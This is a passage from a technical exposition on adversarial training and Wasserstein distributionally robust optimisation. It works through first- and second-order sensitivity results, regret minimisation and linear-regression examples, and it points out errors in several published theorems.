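Over a step of length proportional to ε, the second-order part of the damage changes only by an amount of order ε³, so we can ignore that change. To leading order, setting t = εa raises the clean loss by ½ε²ΦᵀH⁻¹Φ and reduces the damage from the attack by twice that amount. Robust training therefore lowers the robust loss by as much as it raises the clean loss.

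In the running example, H = 2 and the shift is −0.798ε, so the shared leading term is 0.637ε². At ε = 0.1, robust training raises the clean loss from 1 to 1.0074 and lowers the robust loss from 1.3592 to 1.3506. The exact values at four radii follow.

| Radius ε | Damage to the standard model | Leading term, 0.637ε² | Clean-loss cost | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0323 | 0.000064 | 0.000065 | 0.000066 |
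| 0.05 | 0.1696 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1 | 0.3592 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 0.0086 |
| 0.2 | 0.7983 | 0.0255 | 0.0334 | 0.0432 |

For a smooth model with a unique minimiser, adversarial training at a small radius raises the clean loss only slightly, but it also does little to reduce the robust loss. At ε = 0.1, the attack raises the standard model's loss by 36 per cent, and robust training removes about one fortieth of that increase. If adversarial training greatly reduces the robust loss, either the radius is too large for the expansion to be accurate, or the clean loss is so flat in some direction that the parameters can move far enough to make the model much less sensitive.

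*Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for an adversary that can perturb the whole data distribution. When the perturbation radius is small, re-optimising the parameters gives no first-order improvement over keeping a standard minimiser. If there are several standard minimisers, the worst-case loss grows at the lowest of their rates.

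### Where the ε² law fails

When several solutions tie for the lowest clean loss, the robust gain can be of order ε. With the duplicated input described earlier, the coefficients (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have a clean loss of 1. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1, the damage is 0.36 at (2, 0) and 0.25 at (1, 1). If standard training returned (2, 0), switching to (1, 1) would remove almost a third of the damage without raising the clean loss. Robust training then moves the coefficients slightly away from (1, 1), and the ε² law applies to this second, much smaller movement.

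Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, measure the loss of a linear model against noise-free targets θ₀·x, under ℓ2 attacks of radius ε on normally distributed inputs. The standard model, θ₀, fits these targets perfectly, so every residual and every input gradient is zero. For independent inputs with variance 1, they find that attacks raise its loss by exactly ε²‖θ₀‖² and that robust training also gives θ₀ until ε reaches √(2/π), about 0.80. Up to that point, robust training changes neither the loss on clean data nor the loss under attack.

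Beyond the threshold, the clean loss rises quickly. At a radius of 1, the robust solution is θ₀/2, which has a clean loss of ‖θ₀‖²/4 but reduces the robust loss by only about 0.10‖θ₀‖². From a radius of about 1.25, the robust solution is zero. The threshold is lower for models that rely on inputs with little variance. If all the weight is on one input with variance 0.01, the threshold is 0.08, a tenth of its value at variance 1.

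The law also depends on measuring the increase in loss on data for which θ(0) is a minimiser. On new data, the loss generally has some slope at θ(0), so a small parameter shift can raise or lower it by an amount of order ε. In the running example, a training set of 100 examples determines the coefficient with a standard error of about 0.1. If the estimate is 2.1, robust training at ε = 0.1 moves it closer to the true value of 2, and the average loss on new data falls from 1.01 to about 1.00. If the estimate is 1.9, robust training raises the loss from 1.01 to about 1.03. Deng and colleagues' formula for a separate evaluation set includes that set's Hessian but not its slope. The slope can be safely ignored only if the training set is large enough to make it small compared with ε. For the same reason, if a network's training stopped early, its loss can rise or fall by an amount of order ε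 even on its own training data.

### Linear models: residuals and input variance

Deng and colleagues apply the cost formula to several simple models, to find out whether more complex models pay more for robustness. Their Theorem 5.2 covers linear regression under an ℓ2 attack when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance σ². It also assumes that E[x sign(r)] = 0, meaning that the sign of the residual is unrelated to the inputs on average. The coefficients then shrink by a total distance of εE|r|/σ², and since the Hessian is 2σ² in every direction, the clean-loss cost is

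ε²(E|r|)²/σ².

This constant is correct for squared error. The proof uses half the squared error but also drops the factor ½ from the formula for the extra loss on clean data. The estimation error shrinks as the training and test sets grow, but increases with the number of inputs.

Deng and colleagues checked the formula for the increase in clean loss in a two-input regression experiment. They report that the increase divided by the squared radius approached the predicted value as the radius shrank. The increases are tiny; at a relative radius of 0.01, the formula gives about one millionth, compared with a clean loss of 0.01.

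Under this formula, robust training raises clean-data loss more for a linear model that fits badly. The increase also depends on input variance. When the inputs have unequal variances, 1/σ² becomes nᵀΣ⁻¹n, where n is the coefficient vector scaled to length one and Σ = E[xxᵀ]. If a model puts all its weight on an input with variance 0.01, its loss rises a hundred times as much as that of a model with the same residuals that uses an input with variance 1.

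The size of the coefficients does not appear in the formula, which weakens Deng and colleagues' proposal to choose between models by how much robust training raises their clean loss. Suppose two regressions have the same noise and input variance, but true coefficients of 2 and 20. As ε goes to zero, robust training raises the clean loss of both by 0.637ε², but an attack does ten times as much first-order damage to the second. A model with a small increase in clean loss may therefore still be very easy to attack. Because this increase equals the robust gain to leading order, a small increase also means that robust training at a small radius will do little to help.

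### The number of features

Adding features to a linear model reduces its residuals, but it may also give the adversary more inputs to change. Deng and colleagues' Corollary 5.1 studies this with M candidate features. The true coefficients are independent standard normal variables, the features are independent with variance σx², and the noise has variance σξ². A model that uses m of the features leaves the other M − m in its residual, whose average variance is

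(M − m)σx² + σξ².

Deng and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance on clean data caused by robust training first grows as features are added and then shrinks. They therefore suggest considering this drop when selecting features, since even redundant features could make the model less sensitive.

The rise depends on their use of a relative radius, written κ here. The average input norm grows roughly as √m, so each added feature increases the total distance by which the adversary may move the input. Their formula is

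cost ≈ κ² (4/π) [Γ((m+1)/2) / Γ(m/2)]² ((M − m)σx² + σξ²),

where Γ is the gamma function, and the squared ratio is close to m/2. As printed, the formula has an extra factor of 1/σx², so it is correct only when the features have variance 1.

A calculation that is not in the paper separates the effect of the features from the effect of the radius. It uses M = 20 and sets all variances to 1. The last three columns give the increase in clean-data loss divided by the squared radius.

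| Features used | Clean loss before robust training | ℓ2 attack, radius relative to input norm | ℓ2 attack, fixed radius | ℓ∞ attack, fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 46.1 | 10.2 | 50.9 |
| 10 | 11 | 66.6 | 7.0 | 70.0 |
| 15 | 6 | 55.4 | 3.8 | 57.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 12.7 |

With a fixed ℓ2 radius, the extra loss on clean data from robust training falls steadily as features are added. It falls at exactly the same rate as the clean loss under standard training, so the percentage increase is the same for every model.

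The rise and fall comes back under an ℓ∞ attack, even though the radius is fixed, because the adversary may change every feature by the full ε. The extra clean loss is then ε²m(E|r|)²/σx², provided that ε is too small to push any coefficient to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains more generally that high dimension helps an attacker because many small coordinate changes can add up. Whether an extra feature increases the extra clean loss therefore depends on what the adversary can do with it. If an attacker can tamper with each new sensor on a machine separately, the relative ℓ2 radius or the ℓ∞ limit is the better model. The fixed ℓ2 radius is better if the attacker has a fixed total budget for all the sensors.

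### Linear against quadratic models

Theorem 5.1 compares a linear model with a quadratic one that contains squares and products of the inputs. The data come from

y = β₁·x + (β₂·x)² + ξ,

where x has m independent normal coordinates with variance σx², and ξ is normal noise. The quadratic model can therefore represent the true function, while the linear model leaves the curved part in its residual.

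Write b = ‖β₂‖₂²σx² for the average size of the curved part and c = E|ξ| for the average size of the noise. Apart from sampling error, Deng and colleagues claim that

- the linear model pays more if (b − c)² > c²(1 + 2mσx²) / max(σx², 1);
- the quadratic model pays more if (b + c)² < ¾c²(1 + mσx² − 2σx² log m) / min(1, ¾σx²).

Earlier experiments had suggested that robust training's harm to performance on clean data first grows and then shrinks as model capacity increases. Researchers seeking a theoretical explanation interpreted their results to mean that greater capacity reduces the harm when the true function is strongly curved, but can increase it otherwise.

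The claim about weak curvature is wrong as stated. Take one input with variance 1, noise with variance 1, and y = x + 0.2x² + ξ. The condition holds, since (0.2 + 0.798)² is 1.00 and the right-hand side is 1.27, so the quadratic model should pay more. The costs can be worked out directly:

1. The linear model's residual is 0.2x² + ξ, which has a mean absolute value of 0.842. Its cost is 0.842²ε², or 0.71ε².
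2. The quadratic model's residual is just ξ, with a mean absolute value of 0.798. Its slope at x is 1 + 0.4x, which is negative only for the 0.6 per cent of inputs below −2.5.
3. The average of sign(1 + 0.4x) is 0.988, and the average of 2x·sign(1 + 0.4x) is 0.070. Multiplied by 2c, these averages are the two coordinates of Φ.
4. The average squares of the features x and x² are 1 and 3, and the average of their product is zero. The cost is therefore 0.798²(0.988² + 0.070²/3)ε², or 0.62ε².

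So robust training increases the quadratic model's loss on clean data by less. Two steps in Deng and colleagues' proof go in the wrong direction. To bound the quadratic model's increase in loss from below, they divide by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, when they should divide by the largest. They also need the squared length of an average vector to be at least the average squared length, but by Jensen's inequality it is at most that.

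Another argument, also not in the paper, limits how much the quadratic model can pay under an ℓ2 attack. Let g be a polynomial of degree at most two with no constant term, and suppose that a parameter change alters the predictions by g(x). The model's average input slope then changes by at most E‖∇g‖₂. A standard fact about Hermite polynomials is that, for normal inputs,

E‖∇g‖₂² ≤ (2/σx²) E[g²].

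Hence the sensitivity of predictions can fall only at a limited rate as they move away from the standard ones, and robust training raises the quadratic model's clean loss by at most 2ε²c²/σx² for any number of inputs. It raises the linear model's clean loss by ε²(E|r|)²/σx². Adding an independent curved term to symmetric noise cannot reduce its mean absolute value, so E|r| is at least c. The quadratic model's increase is therefore at most twice the linear model's, and it is smaller than the linear model's once E|r| exceeds √2 c.

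This makes the theorem's failure more serious in high dimensions. With 100 inputs, unit variances and ‖β₂‖₂² = 3, the condition for weak curvature still holds comfortably, at 14.4 against 58.4. But robust training raises the linear model's loss on clean data by at least 4.8ε² and the quadratic model's by at most 1.3ε².

Deng and colleagues are still right in general that more capacity does not always reduce the loss that robust training adds on clean data. With 20 inputs, this added loss is about a fifth larger for the quadratic model than for the linear one when the true function is almost purely quadratic and all its terms are small compared with the noise. Their claim about strong curvature also holds whenever mσx² is at least ½, because its condition then implies that E|r| exceeds √2 c.

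### Other sets of features

A regression can use any fixed list of functions v(x), such as powers or products of the inputs, while still being linear in its parameters. The exact cost is hard to interpret in this case, so Deng and colleagues bound it in Theorem 5.3. For an absolute radius and squared error, their bound is

cost ≤ ε² · E‖JᵀJ‖₂ · E[r²] / λmin,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of v(x) with respect to x, ‖·‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, and λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of E[v(x)v(x)ᵀ]. The theorem again assumes that residual signs are unrelated to the features on average. Features that change quickly with the input raise the bound, because an adversary can move them further. Nearly redundant features also raise it by making λmin small, since the parameters can then move a long way with little change to the predictions on clean data.

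This is only an upper bound. If a model's redundant features do not help reduce its sensitivity, the bound may be high even though robust training increases its clean-data loss only slightly.

In Example 5.1, Deng and colleagues use the inputs xᵢ and their scaled squares (xᵢ/2)², with each xᵢ uniform between −1 and 1. They argue that the bound should fall as the number of inputs m grows, because extra features reduce the residuals while E‖JᵀJ‖₂ and the lower limit on λmin do not depend on m. They give λmin as at least 1/5, but E[(xᵢ/2)⁴] is only 1/80, and with two or more inputs the smallest eigenvalue is 1/180. They also give E‖JᵀJ‖₂ as 1, but it grows from 1.08 with one input towards 1.25. These corrections make the bound much looser, but neither quantity changes much with m, so the argument that the bound falls as m grows still holds if the radius is fixed in absolute terms.

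The decline in the example need not hold in Deng and colleagues' own units, which use a relative radius. The bound then contains an extra factor of (E‖x‖₂)², which is close to m/3 and which the example ignores. This factor's growth can outweigh the fall in the residuals until the model includes most of the useful features, as in Corollary 5.1. In their simulations, which used 5,000 examples and averaged 1,000 repetitions, robust training generally harmed performance on clean data less as they added features, though not at every step. The bound does not explain the decline in the simulations.

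### Adding noise to the inputs

Randomised smoothing protects a classifier by adding random noise to its inputs. For an input x, the smoothed version of a classifier f returns the class that f is most likely to predict for x plus noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes symmetric Gaussian noise as the most common choice.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* also notes that later work has combined smoothing with adversarial training and that other researchers have proved negative results about smoothing.

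Randomized smoothing is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for ℓ2 perturbations that applies to any classifier that works well under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49 per cent against perturbations of length below 0.5. In practice, the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out.

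Deng and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 is about whether noise also reduces the loss that robust training adds on clean data. It covers linear regression on inputs x + ϑ, where ϑ is normal noise with variance σr² in each coordinate. For a linear model, averaging the predictions over the noise gives back the original prediction, so the noise matters only during training, when it shrinks the coefficients from β to βσx²/(σx² + σr²).

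The noise affects the cost of robust training in two opposite ways. It increases the variance of the inputs, which lowers the cost, but it also increases the residuals, which raises it. The residual now has three independent parts: the original noise ξ, the signal lost through shrinkage, and the added noise multiplied by the shrunken coefficients. The last two have variances

σx²‖β‖₂² · σr⁴/(σx² + σr²)² and σx²‖β‖₂² · σx²σr²/(σx² + σr²)²,

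which add up to ‖β‖₂²σx²σr²/(σx² + σr²). Deng and colleagues' proof assigns this total to each part separately and so counts it twice. The doubled term appears in the preprint and in the published version of the paper by Deng and colleagues. With the correction, and with normal inputs and noise, the cost with added noise divided by the cost without it is

[σx²/(σx² + σr²)] · [1 + ‖β‖₂²σx²σr² / ((σx² + σr²)σξ²)].

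In the running example, the signal 2x has variance 4 and the original noise has variance 1. If the added noise has variance v, the ratio is (1 + 5v)/(1 + v)². It rises to a peak of 1.56 at v = 0.6, returns to 1 at v = 3, and is below 1 for larger v. More generally, a little added noise raises the ratio whenever the signal has more variance than the original noise. Deng and colleagues correctly claim a reduction only for large σr, but their doubled term would make the ratio return to 1 at v = 7 instead of v = 3.

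The ratio leaves out what the added noise itself does to the clean loss:

| Variance of added noise | Learned coefficient | Clean loss before robust training | Cost of robust training, relative to no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 4.24 | 0.46 |

Noise strong enough to reduce the extra loss from robust training more than triples the clean loss on its own. The theorem also measures that extra loss on noisy inputs, where the shrunken coefficient is the minimiser. The shrunken coefficient does not minimise the loss on the original inputs, so shrinking it further raises that loss at first order. With v = 3 and ε = 0.1, robust training moves the coefficient from 0.5 to about 0.46, which raises the loss on the original inputs by about 0.12. Without the added noise, robust training raises the loss by 0.0074.

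## Perturbing the whole data distribution

Adversarial training limits how far each input may move. Distributionally robust optimisation limits the change to the data distribution as a whole, so the adversary can move some examples a long way if it barely moves others. This changes the size of the parameter shift and gives some examples more influence over it than others.

### An average budget for moving points

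The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest amount of movement that turns one into the other. A transport plan assigns new positions X′ to the original points X. For an order u of at least 1, the distance is

W(P, Q) = min over plans of (E‖X′ − X‖^u)^(1/u),

and the Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within that distance of the data. Bartl and colleagues restate the adversary's choice as adding a displacement Z to the data, subject to E‖Z‖^u ≤ ε^u. This is an average budget, and the order u determines how expensive long moves are. With two examples and ε = 0.1, an adversary that leaves one example in place can move the other by 0.2 at order 1 and by 0.141 at order 2. As u grows, the budget approaches the separate limit of ε on every example. (Other kinds of ball reweight the examples instead of moving them.)

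The adversary may also move only part of an example's probability. It could change the labels too, but they stay fixed in the comparisons below, as in adversarial training.

L_u(θ, ε) is the highest average loss in the ball. Any attack that moves each example by at most ε also satisfies the average limit, so L_u(θ, ε) is never below the robust loss L(θ, ε) of adversarial training. In the running example, at θ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the order-2 ball gives a loss of 1.44 and the per-example limit gives 1.36.

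### The first-order change in the loss

To first order, moving example i by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖gᵢ‖*, where gᵢ is its input gradient. For orders above 1, let v = u/(u − 1). Hölder's inequality then limits the rise in the average loss to εG_u(θ), where

G_u(θ) = (E‖∇x ℓ(θ; x, y)‖*^v)^(1/v).

The adversary reaches this limit by moving each example in its own worst direction, over a distance of

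‖δᵢ‖ = ε (‖gᵢ‖* / G_u)^(v−1).

At order 2, an example with twice the gradient moves twice as far. As u grows, v − 1 approaches zero, so the distance each example moves approaches ε, and G_u approaches the average gradient size G from adversarial training.

Bartl and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that the lowest achievable robust loss rises from ε = 0 at a rate equal to the smallest value of G_u(θ) among the standard minimisers. The theorem covers every finite order above 1. It requires the input gradient to be continuous and to grow no faster than ‖x‖^(u−1). The robust minimisers must also exist and approach standard ones as ε shrinks. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex or the Hessian to be invertible, so it also applies to models with many equally good solutions.

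Two inequalities explain their Remark 3, the earlier result that re-optimising the parameters brings no first-order gain. We can always keep a standard minimiser, so the lowest robust loss exceeds the lowest clean loss by at most the loss the adversary adds at that minimiser. The robust minimiser's clean loss is at least the lowest clean loss, so the gap is also at least the loss the adversary adds at the robust minimiser. As ε shrinks, the robust minimiser approaches a standard one, so to first order this added loss is εG_u, evaluated at a standard minimiser.

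The running example has an exact solution at order 2. The robust loss of the standard coefficient is

(1 + 2ε)² = 1 + 4ε + 4ε²,

while the lowest achievable robust loss is

(√(1 − ε²) + 2ε)² = 1 + 4ε + 3ε² + terms of order ε³.

The two agree up to the term 4ε. Robust training saves only about ε², as it did when each example had its own limit.

### The parameter shift

Theorem 5 of Bartl and colleagues gives the first-order movement of the minimiser. It takes the same form as the per-example influence function, with G_u in place of G:

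θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇G_u(θ(0)) = −ε H⁻¹ E[(‖g‖*/G_u)^(v−1) Mφ].

As before, φ is an example's worst direction and M contains its mixed derivatives. The new factor is the example's share of the budget, so examples with large input gradients affect the parameters more than they would under adversarial training.

The theorem assumes a twice continuously differentiable loss, limits on the growth of its mixed derivatives, an interior minimiser with an invertible Hessian, and robust minimisers that converge to it. Except on a set of probability zero, the mixed derivatives must be zero wherever the input gradient is zero. The norm must be strictly convex, which excludes ℓ1 and ℓ∞, although the formula can still hold for them when the worst direction is unique.

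Linear regression is one of those cases. At order 2, the adversary does most damage by moving each input in proportion to its residual, and the robust loss is

L_2(θ, ε) = (√L(θ, 0) + ε‖θ‖*)².

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy had already proved this identity. When the adversary measures movement in the ℓ∞ norm, ‖θ‖* is the ℓ1 norm, and minimising the expression is the square-root lasso, a standard method for regression with many inputs. The solution generally has no closed form, but Theorem 5 gives

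θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε √L(θ(0), 0) · Σ⁻¹ ∇‖θ‖*.

This is the shrinkage formula for adversarial training with the root-mean-square residual in place of the mean absolute residual, which makes the shift about 25 per cent larger when the residuals are normal. The order-2 formula also needs no assumption about the signs of the residuals, because the average of rx replaces the average of sign(r)x, and least squares always sets the average of rx to zero.

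Under the ℓ2 norm, with uncorrelated inputs of variance σ², every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion, (ε/σ)√(1/R² − 1), where R² is the share of the variance in y that the model explains. At ε = 0.1σ, the coefficients shrink by 5 per cent if R² is 0.8 and by 20 per cent if it is 0.2.

Bartl and colleagues tested the square-root lasso formula on 2,000 simulated observations with ten independent inputs and coefficients between −3 and 1.5. They report a remarkable fit between the predicted and exact shifts. With unlimited data from the same model, the coefficient closest to zero, 0.2, would reach zero at a radius of 0.2 under the formula and at about 0.17 in the exact solution. The two differ because shrinking the other nine coefficients adds residual error.

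In the running example, the exact order-2 minimiser is 2 − ε/√(1 − ε²). At a radius of 0.1 this is 1.899, compared with 1.914 for adversarial training and 1.900 from the first-order formula.

### Does more data shrink the shift?

Deng and colleagues extended their own influence function to Wasserstein balls and reached a different formula. To make the problem tractable, they require each training example to move whole, subject to the same average budget. Their Theorem 6.1 gives the rate of change

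−H⁻¹ M_J φ_J · n^((1−u)/u),

where n is the number of training examples and J is the example with the largest input gradient. The proof puts the entire budget on example J, claiming that this achieves the maximum. Deng and colleagues conclude that at orders above 1, more training data makes the shift smaller.

The claim about the maximum is false for orders above 1. Suppose there are two examples, with gradient norms of 3 and 4. At order 2, an adversary that moves only the second example can move it by √2ε, which raises the average loss by ½ · 4 · √2ε, or about 2.83ε. Moving both examples by the same distance raises it by 3.5ε, and spreading the budget in proportion to the gradients raises it by about 3.54ε.

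| Order u | Best distances for the two examples | Rise in average loss | Rise if only the second moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 2ε | 4.00ε | 4.00ε |
| 1.5 | 0.71ε and 1.26ε | 3.57ε | 3.17ε |
| 2 | 0.85ε and 1.13ε | 3.54ε | 2.83ε |
| 4 | 0.95ε and 1.04ε | 3.51ε | 2.38ε |
| No limit on u | ε and ε | 3.50ε | 2.00ε |

The error grows with the size of the training set. With 10,000 examples of equal gradient, concentrating an order-2 budget on one example raises the average loss only one hundredth as much as spreading it across all of them. Moving one example among n can change the average loss only slightly, which produces the factor n^((1−u)/u).

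When the budget is spread correctly, the factor disappears. The shift is then an average over examples, so it converges to a fixed value as the training set grows. In the running example at order 2, the coefficient shrinks by about ε with either 100 or 10,000 examples, whereas the formula in Theorem 6.1 predicts an average shrinkage of about 0.27ε with 100 examples and 0.04ε with 10,000.

At order 1, putting the whole budget on the example with the largest gradient is optimal, provided that each example moves as a whole and the radius is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. The factor is then n⁰ = 1, so the formula no longer predicts a smaller shift with more data. The condition on the radius is harder to meet in large training sets, because the chosen example moves a distance of nε. With 10,000 examples and a radius of 0.001, it moves 10 units.

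The full order-1 ball also allows the probability at a data point to be split between locations, and then the gradient at the data may not determine the rate at all. In an example from Bartl and colleagues, every data point is at zero, the loss is x², and points may move anywhere between −1 and 1. The gradient at zero is zero, but moving a fraction ε of the probability to 1 requires a radius of exactly ε and raises the average loss by ε. At order 1, a small share of the data can move far even when the radius is small, and a local approximation doesn't capture this. For squared error with unbounded inputs, such moves make the worst-case loss infinite at any positive radius unless θ is zero.

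The shift can still shrink as the sample grows if the radius depends on n. One reason to use a Wasserstein ball is that it can serve as a confidence region, large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. The ball can then be smaller when the sample is larger. Bartl and colleagues study a radius of 1/√n, for which the robust shift is of the same order as the sampling error of the standard estimate. In the running example, both are about 1/√n. At this radius, robust training roughly doubles the average excess loss on new data from the original distribution, from 1/n to 2/n.

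### Minimising regret instead of loss

The first-order shift depends on what the worst case measures. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, argue that minimising the worst-case loss can be too conservative, because it gives no credit for doing well under favourable distributions. They minimise the worst-case regret:

R(θ) = max over P in the ball of { E_P[ℓ(θ)] − min over β of E_P[ℓ(β)] }.

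The regret of θ on a distribution P is the loss of θ on P minus the lowest loss that any choice of parameters could achieve on P. A distribution that gives a high loss for every choice of parameters therefore adds little to the regret.

They illustrate the difference with a newspaper seller who buys copies for 0.1 each, sells them for 2, and must order before knowing demand. Demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and they estimate this distribution from 1,000 draws. The ball has order 2 and radius 10.

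| What the seller optimises | Copies ordered | Worst-case expected profit | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit on the sample | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case expected profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Robust optimisation lowers the order, which raises worst-case profit by 0.21 but also raises worst-case regret by 2.75. Minimising regret raises the order, because a missed sale costs more than an unsold newspaper. If the purchase price is higher, minimising regret can lower the order instead.

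The radius in this example is large and the loss has a kink. For smooth losses and a small radius ε, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the standard minimiser needs no first-order correction if it is unique and the Hessian there is positive definite. Its worst-case regret is of order ε², and the parameters with the lowest worst-case regret differ from it by an amount that shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero (Theorem 3).

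The reason is that the adversary's options are symmetric to first order. If it can shift the data so that the best parameters move by some vector, it can also make them move by the opposite vector. Moving θ in one direction reduces the regret if the best parameters move the same way and increases it if they move the opposite way.

In the running example, with an order-2 ball of small radius ε, the adversary can make the best coefficient about 2 + 2.24ε or 2 − 2.24ε. At ε = 0.1, these are 2.22 and 1.78, and the standard coefficient of 2 has a worst-case regret (the largest avoidable loss) of about 0.05. Distributionally robust training reduces the highest loss by shrinking the coefficient to about 1.9, but this moves it further from 2.22 and roughly doubles the worst-case regret, to about 0.105.

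The standard minimiser is best at every radius when the order is at least 2 and the loss is quadratic in the parameters and data together and strictly convex in the parameters (Theorem 4). These conditions cover estimating a mean by least squares but not linear regression, whose loss contains the product θ²x².

When there are several standard minimisers, robust training selects one with the smallest input gradients. The regret method selects one whose input gradients differ as little as possible, in the worst case, from those of the other standard minimisers. With the duplicated input described earlier and a limit on the length of the coefficient vector, both methods select (1, 1).

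Without such a limit, the worst-case regret in this example jumps from zero to about 1, the whole clean loss, at any positive radius. The adversary only has to make the two copies of the input differ by a tiny amount proportional to the noise. A predictor chosen with knowledge of this change could predict the noise exactly by putting a huge positive coefficient on one copy and a huge negative one on the other. Regret is then a poor guide, because it compares against a predictor that works only under the adversary's distribution.

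Regret can also be much harder to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet show that evaluating it is NP-hard for losses that are the maximum of several linear functions, even at order 1 with the ℓ1 norm. Ordinary Wasserstein robust optimisation is tractable for the same losses. They give a convex approximation whose error is at most proportional to ε when the loss contains no products of parameters and data.

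### Second-order expansions

A first-order formula gives no indication of the radius at which it stops being accurate. For orders above 2, Bartl and colleagues bound the next term from above, using the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, replaces the bound with an exact second-order term. For a fixed model with one input and loss f(x), the result is

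worst-case average loss = E[f] + εG_u + ½ε² E[f″(x) T(x)²] + terms smaller than ε²,

where εT(x) is the first-order optimal displacement of a point at x. Corrections to the displacement itself do not affect the ε² term, so no further optimisation is necessary.

In a numerical test, Sauldubois found that the linear approximation differed markedly from the true worst case beyond a radius of 0.25, while the second-order approximation stayed close. Using the displacement formula to choose a better starting point also reduced the computation time of a neural network that searches for the worst distribution.

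The proof requires assumptions that exclude most training problems. The data distribution must be atomless, meaning that no single point has positive probability, but in a finite training set every example has probability at least 1/n. The slope of the loss must stay away from zero, which fails for squared error wherever a prediction is exact. The proof also requires a concavity condition, which Sauldubois verifies for losses that are strongly concave in the input, but squared error in a linear model is convex in the input.

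These conditions are sufficient for the expansion, but the running example suggests that they are stronger than necessary, because its loss violates both the slope and the concavity conditions and the expansion still gives the correct second-order term. At order 2 and θ = 2, the optimal displacement is proportional to the residual, so E[T²] = 1. Since f″ = 2θ² = 8, the second-order term is 4ε², which matches the ε² term in the exact robust loss, 1 + 4ε + 4ε². At a radius of 0.25, the exact loss is 2.25 and the first-order formula gives 2.

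The expansion assumes fixed parameters. Re-optimising them lowers the ε² coefficient by ½∇G_uᵀH⁻¹∇G_u. This reduction is 1 in the running example, which is why the lowest achievable robust loss has a 3ε² term.

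## Larger perturbations in linear regression

The expansions in the preceding sections start from the standard minimiser and lose accuracy as the radius grows. Linear regression with squared error does not need them, because the worst squared error on an example is exactly (|r| + ε‖θ‖*)². Expanding the square and averaging gives

L(θ, ε) = E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖* E|r| + ε²‖θ‖*².

Robust training therefore adds two penalties on the dual norm to the clean loss E[r²]. Ridge regression similarly adds the penalty λ‖θ‖₂², and the lasso adds λ‖θ‖₁, with a weight λ that the user fixes in advance. Under an ℓ2 attack, the term ε²‖θ‖₂² is a ridge penalty. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the cross term 2ε‖θ‖₁E|r| resembles a lasso penalty, but its weight 2εE|r| depends on how well the model fits.

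When the inputs and noise are normal, E|r| is a fixed multiple of √E[r²]. The robust loss then depends on θ only through the clean loss and the dual norm, and it increases with both. The robust minimiser must therefore have the lowest clean loss of all coefficient vectors whose dual norm is no larger than its own. Ridge and lasso solutions have the same property for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, respectively. As the radius grows, the robust solution therefore follows the same path as ridge regression under an ℓ2 attack, and the same path as the lasso under an ℓ∞ attack. The methods differ in how quickly the solution moves along the path and whether it reaches the end.

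### The path to zero

In the running example, the robust minimiser starts at 2 and falls faster and faster. The table also gives λ = 2/θ − 1, the ridge weight that would produce the same coefficient θ.

| Radius ε | First-order formula | Exact robust minimiser | Equivalent ridge weight | Clean loss | Robust loss | Standard model's loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.920 | 1.914 | 0.045 | 1.007 | 1.351 | 1.359 |
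| 0.5 | 1.601 | 1.459 | 0.37 | 1.293 | 3.148 | 3.596 |
| 0.8 | 1.362 | 0.900 | 1.22 | 2.210 | 4.436 | 6.113 |
| 1 | 1.202 | 0.349 | 4.73 | 3.726 | 4.923 | 8.192 |
| 1.121 | 1.106 | 0 | infinite | 5 | 5 | 9.604 |

At a radius of 1, robust training removes 45 per cent of the damage that the attack does to the standard model, compared with 2.5 per cent at a radius of 0.1. However, the robust model's clean loss at the larger radius is almost four times the minimum.

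Ridge regression never sets a coefficient to exactly zero at a finite weight, whereas the robust solution is zero from a radius of about 1.12. To find this radius for any linear regression, move from θ = 0 a short distance t in some direction v. The robust loss becomes

E[y²] − 2t v·E[xy] + 2tε‖v‖* E|y| + terms of order t².

Zero is a minimiser if no direction lowers the loss at first order, which requires v·E[xy] ≤ ε‖v‖*E|y| for every v. The largest value of v·E[xy] over vectors with ‖v‖* = 1 is the size of E[xy] in the attack's own norm. The condition is therefore

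‖E[xy]‖ ≤ ε E|y|.

Because the robust loss is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Ribeiro and colleagues prove the same result for a finite training set, replacing expectations with averages over the examples.

In the running example, E[xy] is 2 and E|y| is √5 × 0.798, or 1.784, so the threshold is 1.121. Without the noise, E|y| would be 1.596 and the threshold would be 1.25, the value Xing and colleagues found for noise-free targets.

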